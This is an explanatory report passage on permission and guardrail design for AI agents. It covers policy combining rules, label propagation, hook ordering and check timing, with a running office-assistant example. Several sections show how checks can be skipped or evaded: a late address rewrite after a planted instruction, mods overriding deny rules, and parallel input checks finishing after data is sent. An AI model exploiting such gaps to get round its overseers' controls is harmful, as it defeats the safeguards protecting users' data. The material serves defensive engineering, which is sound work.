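A company could also reject a dangerous set of tools before the agent starts. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, do this with the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. (The first author is Chris Schneider, not the Fred B. Schneider of the security automata.) Each tool has a policy, and the Compositor merges the policies of all the tools in a session:

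- The session takes the highest classification of any tool, on a scale of Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted.
- If any tool's policy bans sending data outside, the ban covers the whole session.
- For each security control, the strictest setting applies, from "allow" through "restrict" to "deny".
- The session may use only the network zones that every tool permits.
- The session lasts only as long as the shortest time limit.

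Adding a tool can therefore make the merged policy stricter but never looser. The Compositor has to merge the whole set at once, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

Under the paper's example policies, the Compositor would reject the office assistant's set of tools before the first call. `run_shell` would be Restricted, with a ban on sending data outside and a four-hour limit. `read_file` would be Confidential, `send_email` Internal and `fetch_url` Public. The merged session would be Restricted and banned from sending data outside, but two of its tools do so.

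It has two modes. In Clearance mode, the default, every tool must have a classification as high as the session's. In Taint mode, a tool with a lower classification may handle more sensitive data, as long as the data keeps its higher classification. Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of their 16 example policies.

| | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` with an Internal planning tool | Blocked | Allowed |
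| `read_file` with `fetch_url` | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pairs of policies blocked | 79.2% (95 of 120) | 42.5% (51 of 120) |
| Groups of three blocked | 95.5% (535 of 560) | 60.5% (339 of 560) |

Clearance mode suits a company that wants to approve each tool for the most sensitive data it could receive. Taint mode lets many more tools work together and still keeps anything above Public away from tools that send data outside. Neither mode lets the assistant read a file and email a client, because the email policy is incompatible with all 15 others. That policy combines an Internal classification with outside communication and a "deny" on crossing the firm's boundary. Read literally, the published rules would reject the email tool even on its own.

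This merging also ignores the order of calls, so reading the salaries and then emailing gets the same verdict as emailing and then reading them. A second phase tracks order while the agent works. It raises the session's classification when the agent opens sensitive data, never lowers it, and ends the session if the agent then tries to send something outside.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads public documents, queries employee salaries and then tries to upload data to the cloud, which the second phase blocks. Under the published rules, however, the first phase would have rejected this set of tools at the start, because the database tool is Confidential and the upload tool sends data outside. It would also have rejected the tools in the paper's harmless example, where an agent reads only public data and posts a summary to Slack. The examples therefore explain the second phase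 better than they show how the two phases would work together.

Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can notice a false block and correct the policy, but can't undo a leak. They also recommend splitting long workflows into smaller sessions. Their percentages depend on the policies they chose, and they didn't measure how often real agents completed tasks or how often attacks on them succeeded. If the firm's staff need to email documents every day, they will probably ask for an exception or use a different assistant, and neither is necessarily safer.

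### When labels spread too far

Labels and budgets normally only get stricter, so a long session can lose one permission after another, and each new task inherits the restrictions of earlier tasks.

The simplest remedy is to reset the context's budget between tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that this reduced false blocks on hard harmless scenarios from 45% to 20%. This is a large improvement, but 20% is still high for everyday work. The reset is also safe only if the old text leaves the model's context at the same time. Otherwise, the salaries could still be in the conversation after the restriction is gone. A reset doesn't help with a task that needs both the salaries and an outside email.

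Instead of clearing everything, software could try to identify which messages influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that does this, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. An email about lunch could then have a less restrictive label even though the salary file was in the context earlier. FIDES uses a more cautious method instead, which has the advantage of not relying on software to judge influence correctly.

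The firm can also ask a person to approve the blocked call. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, the reviewer sees which tool the software blocked and which label caused it, but not the full history of the labels. The reviewer may therefore struggle to tell whether a "private" email contains salaries or just comes from a conversation that contained them earlier. Microsoft is considering clearer approval screens, as well as labels that apply to single messages or expire when the software condenses the conversation.

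### The quality of tool descriptions

All the data-flow systems depend on someone describing the tools and data correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with manifests of three different qualities.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

With naive manifests, ChainCaps let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. All three attack figures are multiples of one eleventh, so the test may have included as few as 11 attacks, but the gap is too large for chance alone to explain. A checklist recovered most of the protection, which is encouraging. ChainCaps also includes a program that flags common mistakes, such as a source with no budget or a permission that covers every address.

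A tool may have no label. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a new file reader leaves everything that tool reads unprotected. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter. ChainCaps instead blocks unknown sinks, which it identifies from keywords in the tools' names and descriptions. In the researchers' test, keyword matching found every real sink but also flagged many harmless tools.

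Who writes the descriptions also matters. Schneider and colleagues point out that a tool's developers know best what it does but have an incentive to choose the most permissive policy that lets it run. They recommend that developers write the policies, while a central security team sets minimum classifications and audits the results. Someone has to update the descriptions when a tool changes. If a new version of `summarize` started sending its text to an outside service but kept its old manifest, ChainCaps would still let it handle the salaries.

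## Which rule wins when two rules disagree?

Suppose the firm turns its policy on email into three permission rules:

1. Allow `send_email`.
2. Ask if the email has an attachment.
3. Deny if the attachment is the salary file.

An email with the March report attached matches the first two rules, and an email with the salary file matches all three. Rules can overlap like this without anyone having made a mistake, and the software then has to turn several verdicts into one decision. The procedure for doing this is called the combining rule. Products use different combining rules, so with the same three rules, one product can send an email that another holds for approval.

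### Six combining rules

Access control systems had this problem long before AI agents did. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a standard language for access policies, in which every policy specifies its own combining rule. The standard includes deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first match (which it calls "first-applicable"), and users can define others. The table lists three more.

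| Combining rule | Decision | Does the order of writing matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny if any matching rule denies | No |
| Permit-overrides | Allow if any matching rule allows | No |
| First match | The verdict of the first matching rule in the list | Yes |
| Last match | The verdict of the last matching rule in the list | Yes |
| Numbered priority | The verdict of the matching rule with the highest number | Only if it breaks ties |
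| Most specific | The verdict of the matching rule with the narrowest condition | Only if it breaks ties |

One rule is more specific than another if every call that matches it also matches the other, but not the reverse.

It is easy to see why order doesn't matter under deny-overrides. Number the verdicts allow = 0, ask = 1 and deny = 2. If the matching rules give the verdicts v₁ to vₙ, then

decision = max(v₁, …, vₙ)

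and the highest number in a list stays the same however one shuffles the list. MAS-Guard, the Oracle system described earlier, likewise takes the most restrictive verdict when its checks disagree.

The next table applies each combining rule to the firm's three rules. Deny-overrides has two rows because a product's designers have to choose whether "ask" outranks "allow".

| Combining rule | No attachment | March report attached | Salary file attached |
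|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides, ask outranks allow | Send | Ask | Block |
| Deny-overrides, allow outranks ask | Send | Send | Block |
| Permit-overrides | Send | Send | Send |
| First match, list as written | Send | Send | Send |
| First match, list reversed | Send | Ask | Block |
| Last match, list as written | Send | Ask | Block |
| Last match, list reversed | Send | Send | Send |
| Numbered priority (allow 10, ask 20, deny 30) | Send | Ask | Block |
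| Most specific | Send | Ask | Block |

With first match, the permission at the top matches every email, so the software never reaches the other two rules. An administrator who moves this list from a last-match product to a first-match product has to reverse it, or the assistant will send out the salary file. With numbered priority, the result depends on the numbers given to the rules. "Most specific" works well here because the conditions nest: emails with the salary file are a subset of emails with attachments, which are a subset of all emails.

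XACML also has a combining rule called only-one-applicable, which returns "Indeterminate", the standard's term for an error, if more than one policy applies. If each of the firm's rules were a separate policy, both emails with attachments would produce this result. An administrator who believes the policies never overlap can use only-one-applicable to find out if they do.

### Where "ask" ranks

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and the first match decides. Docker Agent, which runs agents from a configuration file, instead checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*.

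Under the firm's three rules, an agent that follows Claude Code's order asks before emailing the March report, while one that follows Docker Agent's order sends it without asking. Under either order, the agent can send an email with no attachment but can't send one with the salary file, so an administrator who tests only those two cases won't notice the difference.

Each order makes a different kind of exception easy. In Claude Code, a firm can allow a whole tool but require a prompt for some of its uses, as the firm does with attachments. In Docker Agent, a firm can require a prompt for a whole tool but allow some of its uses without one, such as the harmless shell command `ls`, which lists files. With those same two rules in Claude Code, the ask rule would cause a prompt even for `ls`.

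The comparison covers only the order of checks, and an actual setup would take more work. An email tool would probably connect to Claude Code through an add-on server, and Claude Code skips conditions on such a tool's parameters when it loads a settings file. The firm would therefore need a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before a tool call, to test for an attachment.

Claude Code's order also has an exception. When the user turns on the sandbox with its default settings, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that general prompt. An ask rule for a specific command, such as `git push`, still causes a prompt.

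Docker makes an exception for ask rules set for a session. If a user chooses "always ask" for a tool during a session, or an application sets the same rule through Docker's session interface, Docker always prompts, whatever the session's safety mode. Read literally, "always" includes calls that a configuration file allows, but Docker doesn't discuss that case.

Ask rules in Docker's configuration files are much weaker. They apply only when no deny or allow rule matches, and three of Docker's four safety modes then override them with their own decision. The fourth mode already prompts for every call without an allow rule. Leaving hooks aside, an ask rule therefore changes the result only in a session with no chosen mode, where it can add a prompt before a read-only tool. If a firm writes "ask if there is an attachment" in this file, the rule may never cause a prompt.

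XACML has no "ask" verdict, but a permission can carry an obligation, an action that must accompany it, such as getting a manager's approval. Software that can't carry out the obligation has to refuse access. Under permit-overrides, an obligation can be missed, because the software can stop at the first permission it finds, before reaching one that requires approval. OASIS warns that the obligations returned can vary, and defines an ordered version of the combining rule for policies where this matters.

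### When no rule matches

If the firm deletes all three rules, whether the assistant can send an email depends on the default for actions that no rule covers. That default is a separate choice from how denials and permissions rank.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, decides in three steps:

1. If any "forbid" policy matches, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any "permit" policy matches, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

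Cedar would therefore refuse the email. AWS reports that it used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decisions follow this pattern and don't depend on the order of the policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same procedure for agents' tool calls, where conditions can refer to a tool's parameters.

XACML's deny-overrides returns "NotApplicable" when nothing matches, which leaves the decision to other policies or the software that enforces the result. Two other combining rules always return a decision. Permit-unless-deny allows the call if no rule denies it, and deny-unless-permit denies the call if no rule allows it. Under deny-unless-permit, one permission outweighs any number of denials, so the firm's three rules would allow the salary file to be sent. Cedar also denies a call that no rule allows, but a single denial overrides any number of permissions.

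Agent products can also ask the user. In manual mode, Claude Code normally asks about an action that could change something. In `dontAsk` mode, it denies calls that would otherwise cause a prompt. Docker Agent labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, then applies the session's safety mode.

| Label of the call | Strict mode | Balanced mode | Restricted mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
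| Safe | Ask | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Destructive or unknown | Ask | Ask | Deny | Allow |

`send_email` isn't a read-only tool, so it would count as unknown unless its developer had marked it as destructive. Balanced mode would prompt for approval before sending the email, restricted mode would block it, and autonomous mode would allow it. Restricted mode is meant for agents that run unattended, where a prompt would go unanswered.

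### When a rule fails

A rule can also fail to return a verdict. Suppose the third rule looks up the attachment in a list of payroll documents, and the list is temporarily unavailable.

Cedar skips a policy that produces an error. The permission to send email still matches, so the assistant sends the salaries. Cedar's documentation explains this choice with the example of an application that works well with 100 policies. If any error led to a denial, adding a 101st policy with a mistake in it could make the application refuse every request. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so the application can still refuse the call.

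In XACML, if a deny rule fails to evaluate and a permit rule succeeds, deny-overrides returns "Indeterminate", with a note that the true answer could have been permit or deny. An older version of deny-overrides, which the standard keeps for compatibility, treats a policy that fails to evaluate as a denial.

The argument for Cedar's approach is reasonable for ordinary policies, because a broken policy about lunch bookings shouldn't stop all work. It is weaker for a rule that protects salaries, so the firm's software should check Cedar's error report and refuse any call for which such a rule has failed.

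### Exceptions to a broad denial

The main drawback of deny-overrides is that a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad denial. In Anthropic's example, a user denies all commands that begin with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`, because deny rules take precedence over allow rules, however specific the allow rule is.

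The firm would face this if its outside accountant needed the salary file every month. A new rule, "allow if the salary file is going to the accountant", would do nothing as long as the third rule denies every email with that file.

The most direct remedy is to put the exception inside the denial. Cedar has an `unless` clause for this purpose. The firm's rule would look roughly like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
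when   { context.attachment == "salaries.xlsx" }
unless { context.recipient == "payroll@accountant.example" };
```

In an example from Cedar's documentation, a photo-sharing site forbids users to view photos tagged "Private" unless they own them. Jane has a permission that names both her and one of Kevin's private photos, but Cedar still denies her access because the rule's only exception is for owners.

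A second remedy is to rely on denial by default instead of writing a deny rule. Cedar distinguishes an explicit deny, which comes from a policy, from an implicit deny, which happens when no policy allows the request. A new permission can override an implicit deny but not an explicit one. A Docker user could therefore choose restricted mode, which would block almost all `aws` commands, and add an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`. Somebody would then have to list every other call the agent needs, apart from those Docker already considers safe.

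The firm could also replace the denial with an ask rule, so that a person approves each exception. This is sensible for one email a month.

Claude Code also lets users make exceptions to rules that deny access to files. If a user's deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`, Claude Code blocks all files whose names end in `.env`, which often hold passwords, except those called `sample.env`. The exclamation mark exempts files only from the denials listed before it, so these rules behave like a last-match system. If the order is reversed, Claude Code blocks `sample.env` as well. An exception also can't unblock a file in a folder that another rule blocks entirely, or cancel a denial from a different settings file.

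These remedies all require someone to change the denial or avoid writing it. But people often write policies as a general rule followed by exceptions, and the person who needs an exception may not be able to edit the general rule. This is the argument for letting the most specific rule win or giving rules numbered priorities. If the most specific rule won, the accountant's exception would work as written.

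But sometimes neither rule is more specific. Suppose one rule allows any email to Harlow and another denies any email with an attachment. An email to Harlow with the March report attached matches both, and neither condition contains the other, so the software still needs a way to break the tie. A more serious problem is that if the more specific rule wins, anyone who can write a narrow permission can override a company-wide ban. In Cedar, by contrast, a denial always wins. According to its documentation, this means a reader can understand a denial without knowing which permissions exist or which ones someone may add later.

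When rules have different priority numbers, the higher number wins, so the firm can decide which exceptions outrank which bans. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service that uses Cedar conditions but adds a configurable priority, so a denial wins only if its priority is high enough. But nobody can tell what a rule does without checking the others. A ban with priority 30 stops working if someone writes a matching permission with priority 31. That may be acceptable when one team writes all the rules, but it is riskier when several parties do.

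### Whose rule wins

Rules often come from people with different authority. In an example from OASIS, a person may set some of the conditions for disclosing their personal information, and the company that holds it may set others. Within a large company, the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the policy.

XACML handles this by nesting. Rules belong to policies, policies belong to policy sets, and each level has its own combining rule. The firm could use this to allow exceptions without giving up deny-overrides:

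1. The personnel department's policy uses first match. Its first rule permits sending the salary file to the accountant, and its second denies sending it to anyone else.
2. The IT department's policy denies email to any address that isn't on the approved list.
3. A policy set combines the two policies with deny-overrides.

The email can go out if the accountant's address is on the approved list. Otherwise, IT's denial wins. The personnel department can make exceptions to its own ban but not to IT's, and IT doesn't need to know what those exceptions are.

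Claude Code combines rules from administrators, users and projects with deny-overrides. A user can't lift an administrator's denial, and a project can't lift a user's, but a user can deny something the administrator allows. An administrator who also wants to control what is allowed can make the company's settings the only source of rules. A company can also require an approval prompt for specific tools that connect to outside services. Where that setting reaches Claude Code, the prompt appears on every call, even in a mode that normally skips prompts.

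Mods, which are extensions that a user installs, can break this order. A mod can approve a call that the user's own deny rule blocks if the computer has no administrator's settings and the user isn't logged in with a business account. If the computer has such settings or the user is logged in with a business account, the denial stands by default, but the company can change that. A session that runs on an access key doesn't count as a business login, even if the user has a business login stored. A programmer working alone therefore can't assume a deny rule is final after installing someone else's mod.

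Docker Agent distinguishes the user from the agent's author, who may be a stranger on the internet. It merges their rules into one list, so a denial from either blocks a call, and a permission from either lets it run if neither denies it.

Docker takes the safety mode from the command line first, then from the user's saved settings. If the user hasn't chosen a mode in either place, Docker uses the setting that the file's author gave the particular agent, or if there is none, the author's setting for the whole file.

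That assurance covers only modes. Docker also states that allow rules override the mode, even strict mode, and that an author's allow rules count as much as the user's. If someone downloads an agent whose file allows all tools and runs it in strict mode, expecting to approve every call, the agent could run without ever asking for approval. The user's own deny rules would still apply, but the user has to think of them in advance. Claude Code is more cautious because it ignores a project's permissions until the user trusts the folder.

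### Requiring and granting in Tether

Merging everyone's rules into one list also makes it hard for one party to accept some of another's permissions without giving them the same weight as its own rules. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy language with two ways to include another policy. If policy A *requires* policy B, both must allow a call. If A *grants* B, B's permissions count only when none of A's own rules matches the call, so they can relax only A's default.

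Tether's decision is equivalent to the following steps:

1. If any required policy denies the action, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if any of the policy's own rules matches, combine the matching rules with deny-overrides.
3. Otherwise, allow the action if the default is "allow" or any granted policy allows it. If not, deny it.

Suppose the payroll team's policy for the office assistant has the default "deny". It requires the company's policy and grants a policy from a calendar tool's vendor.

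| Call | Company's policy (required) | Payroll's own rules | Vendor's policy (granted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the salary file to a client | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Email a supplier that payroll has banned | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Send a calendar invitation | Allow | No match | Allow | Allow |
| Post to a public website | Allow | No match | Deny | Deny |

The vendor's policy can fill a gap in payroll's rules but can't undo them, so payroll can include it without giving the vendor much power. But granting doesn't solve the problem of exceptions, because an exception to one of payroll's denials still has to go into that denial's condition, as in Cedar.

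The company has to choose its own default carefully. A required policy limits everything, so if the company's policy denied every call it didn't mention, payroll's assistant could make none of those calls. Sistla and colleagues set their sample policies to "allow" by default, which suits a policy of a few firm bans.

They proved four properties of the language with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs:

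- Adding permissions to a policy can't undo a denial by one of its own rules.
- Nothing in a policy can bypass a policy it requires.
- The order in which someone lists the rules, required policies or granted policies doesn't affect the decision.
- A denied action doesn't change Tether's record of labels and privileges.

The last property matters because Tether keeps a record of which files contain sensitive data. If the assistant tries to copy the salary file into a public report and Tether denies the copy, the report keeps its public label. If Tether allows the copy, it marks the report as sensitive, and an upload command that worked before the copy now fails.

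Tether is designed for agents with a shell. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the computer's files, holds the command's network requests, and applies the policy to the operations it observes rather than to the command's text. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy allows them. The proofs cover the policy language but not the software that interprets the operations. Sistla and colleagues tested that software with randomly generated sequences of file operations, and also had a model try to get past the whole system. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps, though this test had only ten tasks.

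They also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for system administration and software engineering agents. The table compares Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews calls instead of the user.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
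| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With Tether's policy in its instructions, the judge blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether but missed more attacks than it had with its default rules. Most of the difference in false blocks between Tether and the judge with its default rules came from the smaller benchmark, where that judge blocked 35.3% of harmless runs and Tether blocked 2.3%.

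The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could observe and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that needed services they couldn't imitate, runs they couldn't replay from start to finish, and runs with background programs or database operations. They also left out attacks that break no rule about moving data, such as a harmful code change in a file the agent may edit. They report that 28.2% of the remaining runs they could replay on one benchmark, and 22.1% on the other, would need a model to inspect the content. A stricter policy that bans background programs and databases could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, but they don't report how much legitimate work it would stop.

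The comparison with auto mode therefore uses only cases that suit Tether. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. They used each task's description to set its permitted files and addresses. They didn't use the attack descriptions for this, but a company with a new policy would probably still see more false blocks at first.

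At a false-block rate of 4.7%, if one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stopped. Of the 74 false blocks in the test, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and 7 involved undeclared internet addresses. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer, which opens secret files even if the agent has no use for them. Tether can only allow or deny, but Sistla and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask the user about the unrequested changes and undeclared addresses.

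## When does the order in which guardrails run change the result?

Under deny-overrides, any number of checks can run in any order without changing the decision, as long as they all receive the same call, none of them changes anything, and the software doesn't stop before it has either a denial or every verdict. Suppose the firm has two checks on `send_email`. A piece of code compares the recipient with the list of clients and staff, and a model judge checks the text for salary figures. The email goes out only if both allow it, so the decision is the same whichever runs first.

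The order still affects speed, because the software can stop at the first denial. Let c be the average time a check takes and p the share of calls it denies. If checks A and B deny calls independently of each other, the average times are

A first: c_A + (1 − p_A) c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − p_B) c_A

so A should go first if c_A / p_A is smaller than c_B / p_B. If the code takes 2 milliseconds, the judge takes 2 seconds, and each denies 5% of emails, running the code first saves about a tenth of a second per email and one judge call in twenty.

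Skipping the remaining guardrails is safe only after a verdict that no other verdict can override. Microsoft's SRE Agent, which investigates incidents in computer systems, runs hooks one after another. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, either a "deny" or an "ask" ends the chain. Suppose one hook returns "ask" for any attachment and another returns "deny" for the salary file. If the attachment hook runs first, the user gets a prompt and can approve sending the file, because the other hook never runs. In the opposite order, the agent can't send the file.

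The SRE Agent runs built-in hooks first, then those for the particular agent, then those an administrator has set for all agents. The last group is therefore the most likely to be skipped, and Microsoft warns against relying on it as a final safeguard.

### Guardrails that change the message

Order matters much more when a guardrail can edit a call. Suppose the firm has one guardrail that removes account numbers from outgoing emails and another that blocks any email that contains an account number. The assistant writes, "Please pay into account 40718832."

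| Order | Text the blocking guardrail receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, then block | "Please pay into account [removed]." | The email goes out without the number |
| Block, then remove | "Please pay into account 40718832." | The software blocks the email |

Let R(x) be the text x after removal, and B(x) the blocking guardrail's verdict on x. The verdict is B(R(x)) if removal runs first and B(x) if blocking runs first. The two guardrails commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, only if these verdicts are equal for every x. Even a guardrail that only changes spacing may not commute with the blocker, since closing a gap can turn two short numbers into something that looks like an account number.

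The right order depends on what the firm wants. If it only wants to stop account numbers from leaving the firm, removing them first lets more emails through, though an email telling a client where to pay is of little use without the number. If an account number in an email suggests a problem, such as a planted instruction, blocking first brings it to someone's attention. With removal first, the blocker helps only if it recognises numbers that the remover misses, so it will never block anything if both use the same search pattern.

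Some libraries let whoever writes the list of guardrails choose their order. *Crate adk_guardrail* documents a Rust library in which each tool guardrail receives the arguments as the previous one left them, and the first denial ends the evaluation. Swapping two guardrails in the list can therefore change what the assistant sends.

Order also matters for guardrails with side effects, even if the final text is the same. Docker Agent shortens tool results longer than 2,000 lines or 50 KiB and saves the full version in a temporary file. According to Docker's *Hooks*, it removes passwords and keys first, so that the removal covers the whole result before anything is saved to disk. In the opposite order, the model could still receive a clean excerpt while the file contained the passwords and keys.

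Order also matters when a guardrail keeps state between calls. Suppose a guardrail allows 20 emails an hour and counts every call it examines. If it runs before the address check, 20 attempts to email strangers use up the allowance, and the assistant can't email a client until the next hour. If it runs after the address check, it counts only emails to permitted addresses.

### Rewriting a call after the check

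Now suppose the address check runs first, and a later guardrail replaces clients' old addresses with current ones from a contacts file. The assistant writes to Harlow's old address, which is on the approved list, so the address passes the check. The later guardrail then replaces it with a new address that isn't on the list, perhaps because a planted instruction led the assistant to edit the contacts file. No guardrail checks the new address before the email is sent.

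A check on a call doesn't cover a different version that the software runs afterwards. Every check must therefore have passed the exact version that runs. Software can ensure this by finishing all rewriting before the checks start, or by repeating the checks after each rewrite. Repeating the rewriting as well may never end. For example, if one guardrail adds a signature and another removes it, the call keeps changing.

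Claude Code's auto mode has a version of this rule. Its judge reviews the model's original call. If a hook then changes the arguments without returning its own verdict, Anthropic says that Claude Code can deny the changed call. In some sessions, the model can then request the changed version itself so that the judge reviews it. Hooks still run on this second request and can deny it, but Claude Code discards any further edits, so "what runs is what the server reviewed". Certain hooks that edit shell commands and file changes are exceptions.

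*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail written in Lean, the proof-checking language that Tether's developers also used. When the guardrail denies a call, the model can use its feedback to correct the call, or Lean can repair the call and supply a proof. A proof would deal with the problem of unchecked rewrites, but a repaired call can comply with the policy and still not be what the employee wanted.

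Even if a call doesn't change, a check on it can become outdated because the call refers to things outside itself, such as a report that someone edits after a manager has approved it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) mentions work on ten open-source browser agents with the same flaw, where a web page could change between the agent's plan and its action.

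*Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (2025) tested three countermeasures together on 66 tasks: rewriting the user's request, monitoring for changes in the data, and fusing tools. The model that rewrites requests is instructed to turn "check first, then act" into a single safe step, or to have the agent confirm the current state immediately before acting. Together, the measures reduced the share of runs with a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a modest improvement on a small set of tasks. For attachments, the firm can more reliably prevent the problem by storing the copy that the manager approved and sending exactly that one.

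### Docker Agent's pipeline

Docker Agent uses both methods of keeping checks up to date. Most rewriting happens before the checks, and a late rewrite triggers a second round of checks. Suppose the firm runs its assistant in balanced mode and has no permission rules for email. The firm has written three hooks: one removes account numbers, one compares the recipient with the approved list, and one replaces old addresses.

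1. **Transformation.** Hooks that edit arguments run one after another. The account number disappears from the email.
2. **Mandatory guards.** These run at the same time as each other, on the edited call, and can't change it. A "deny" is final, an "ask" forces a prompt unless a permission rule denies the call, and an "allow" doesn't skip anything later. Harlow's old address passes.
3. **Older mandatory hooks.** Docker keeps an earlier kind of compulsory check for existing setups. The firm has none.
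4. **Permission rules.** No deny, allow or ask rule matches.
5. **Safety mode.** Balanced mode calls for a prompt, because Docker doesn't know whether `send_email` is safe.
6. **Approval hooks.** These run only when the safety mode calls for a prompt, and they can approve the call, deny it or edit it. Here, the firm's third hook replaces Harlow's address.
7. **Recheck.** Because the call has changed, Docker runs the mandatory checks and permission rules again. The new address isn't on the list, so the guard from step 2 denies the email. If it had returned a new "ask" instead, an approval from earlier in the session wouldn't have counted.
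8. **The user.** If nothing has settled the matter, Docker prompts the user.

Docker doesn't repeat step 1 after a late rewrite. If the third hook also added a footer with the firm's account number, the number would go out, because the hook that removes account numbers would already have run. The firm could prevent this with a guard in step 2 that blocks account numbers, since Docker does repeat step 2. Docker recommends doing all rewriting in step 1, which also avoids repeating step 2.

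The extra guard would also help when a transformation hook crashes. By default, Docker logs a warning and continues with the unedited call, whereas a crashed guard blocks the call. Developers can make transformation hooks block the call when they crash, too.

Approval hooks are a poor place for a check that must always run. If the firm put its recipient check in step 6 and later added an allow rule for `send_email` to cut down on approval prompts, the check would stop running without any visible sign of failure.

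### The order of checks in Claude's Agent SDK

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, runs hooks before permission rules. Anthropic lists six steps:

1. Hooks run. A hook can deny the call or pass it on.
2. If a deny rule matches, the call is blocked.
3. If an ask rule matches, the call goes to the callback in step 6.
4. The permission mode applies. The most permissive mode approves nearly every call that gets this far.
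5. If an allow rule matches, the call runs.
6. The callback, a function in the developer's own program, decides whatever is left, for example by showing the user a prompt.

Suppose the firm has a deny rule for `run_shell` and an ask rule for `send_email`, and a developer adds a hook that returns "allow" for any call that looks harmless. The hook's "allow" doesn't override either rule, so step 2 still blocks a harmless-looking shell command, and a harmless-looking email still goes to the callback.

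In Microsoft's SRE Agent, by contrast, a hook that returns "allow" skips the access policies that come after the hooks, including a company-wide denial, though a later hook can still deny the call. Microsoft logs every such override and advises companies to let only trusted administrators write hooks. An administrator who moves a hook from one product to the other could therefore override a denial without editing it.

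The callback has the same weakness as Docker's approval hooks, because a call approved in step 4 or 5 never reaches it. If the firm puts its recipient check in the callback and then adds `send_email` to the list of allowed tools, the check will most likely stop running on all emails. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning in this case, but it doesn't detect allow rules from a settings file. Anthropic recommends a hook for checks that must cover approved calls.

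A designer can also fix the order and reject invalid combinations of guardrails. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests language models as operators in simulated control rooms, with ten optional guardrails that always run in the same order. A lock that prevents certain alarms from being suppressed runs after a model that can veto actions, so that the lock still applies if someone overrides the veto. The simulator won't start if a user turns on a guardrail without another one it depends on.

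### Checks that run alongside the agent

Docker's mandatory guards run in parallel with each other, but the tool doesn't run until they have all finished. Input checks in OpenAI's Agents SDK run in parallel with the agent itself by default. If an employee types "Email everyone's salary to my home address" and the input check takes two and a half seconds, the agent can start working on the request before the check finishes.

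| Time | Agent | Input check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The model receives the request | Starts |
| 1 s | `read_file` opens the salary file | Still running |
| 2 s | `send_email` sends the salaries | Still running |
| 2.5 s | The SDK stops the run | Fails |

The check gave the right result, and the log will show that it stopped the run, but the salary data has already been sent. How much this matters depends on the tools. If the assistant has only read a file, stopping the run may prevent any harm, but it can't undo an email or a page request with data in its URL.

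If the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, the check finishes before the model starts. The employee's request then fails before any tool runs, but every legitimate request takes two and a half seconds longer. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more.

For the office assistant, the firm could avoid most of this trade-off by letting the model start at once but holding back `send_email`, `fetch_url` and `run_shell` until the input check passes. A tool check on `send_email` would also have caught this email, because tool checks run before the tool does, even if the input check hasn't finished.

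### Edit automata

Fred B. Schneider's security automata can only let an action through or stop the program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker generalised them to edit automata, which can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert a new one. Such a monitor could hold back an email until a manager approves it, then reinsert it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that suppressing and reinserting actions lets these monitors enforce more policies than halting alone. But the paper also stresses that an agent's effects on the outside world may be irreversible, so the monitor has to intervene before the email goes out.

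In *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (2005), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker turned the idea into a language for monitoring Java programs. Before a program does something sensitive, each policy returns one of six suggestions. The examples here apply these suggestions to the office assistant.

| Suggestion | What happens if the monitor follows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
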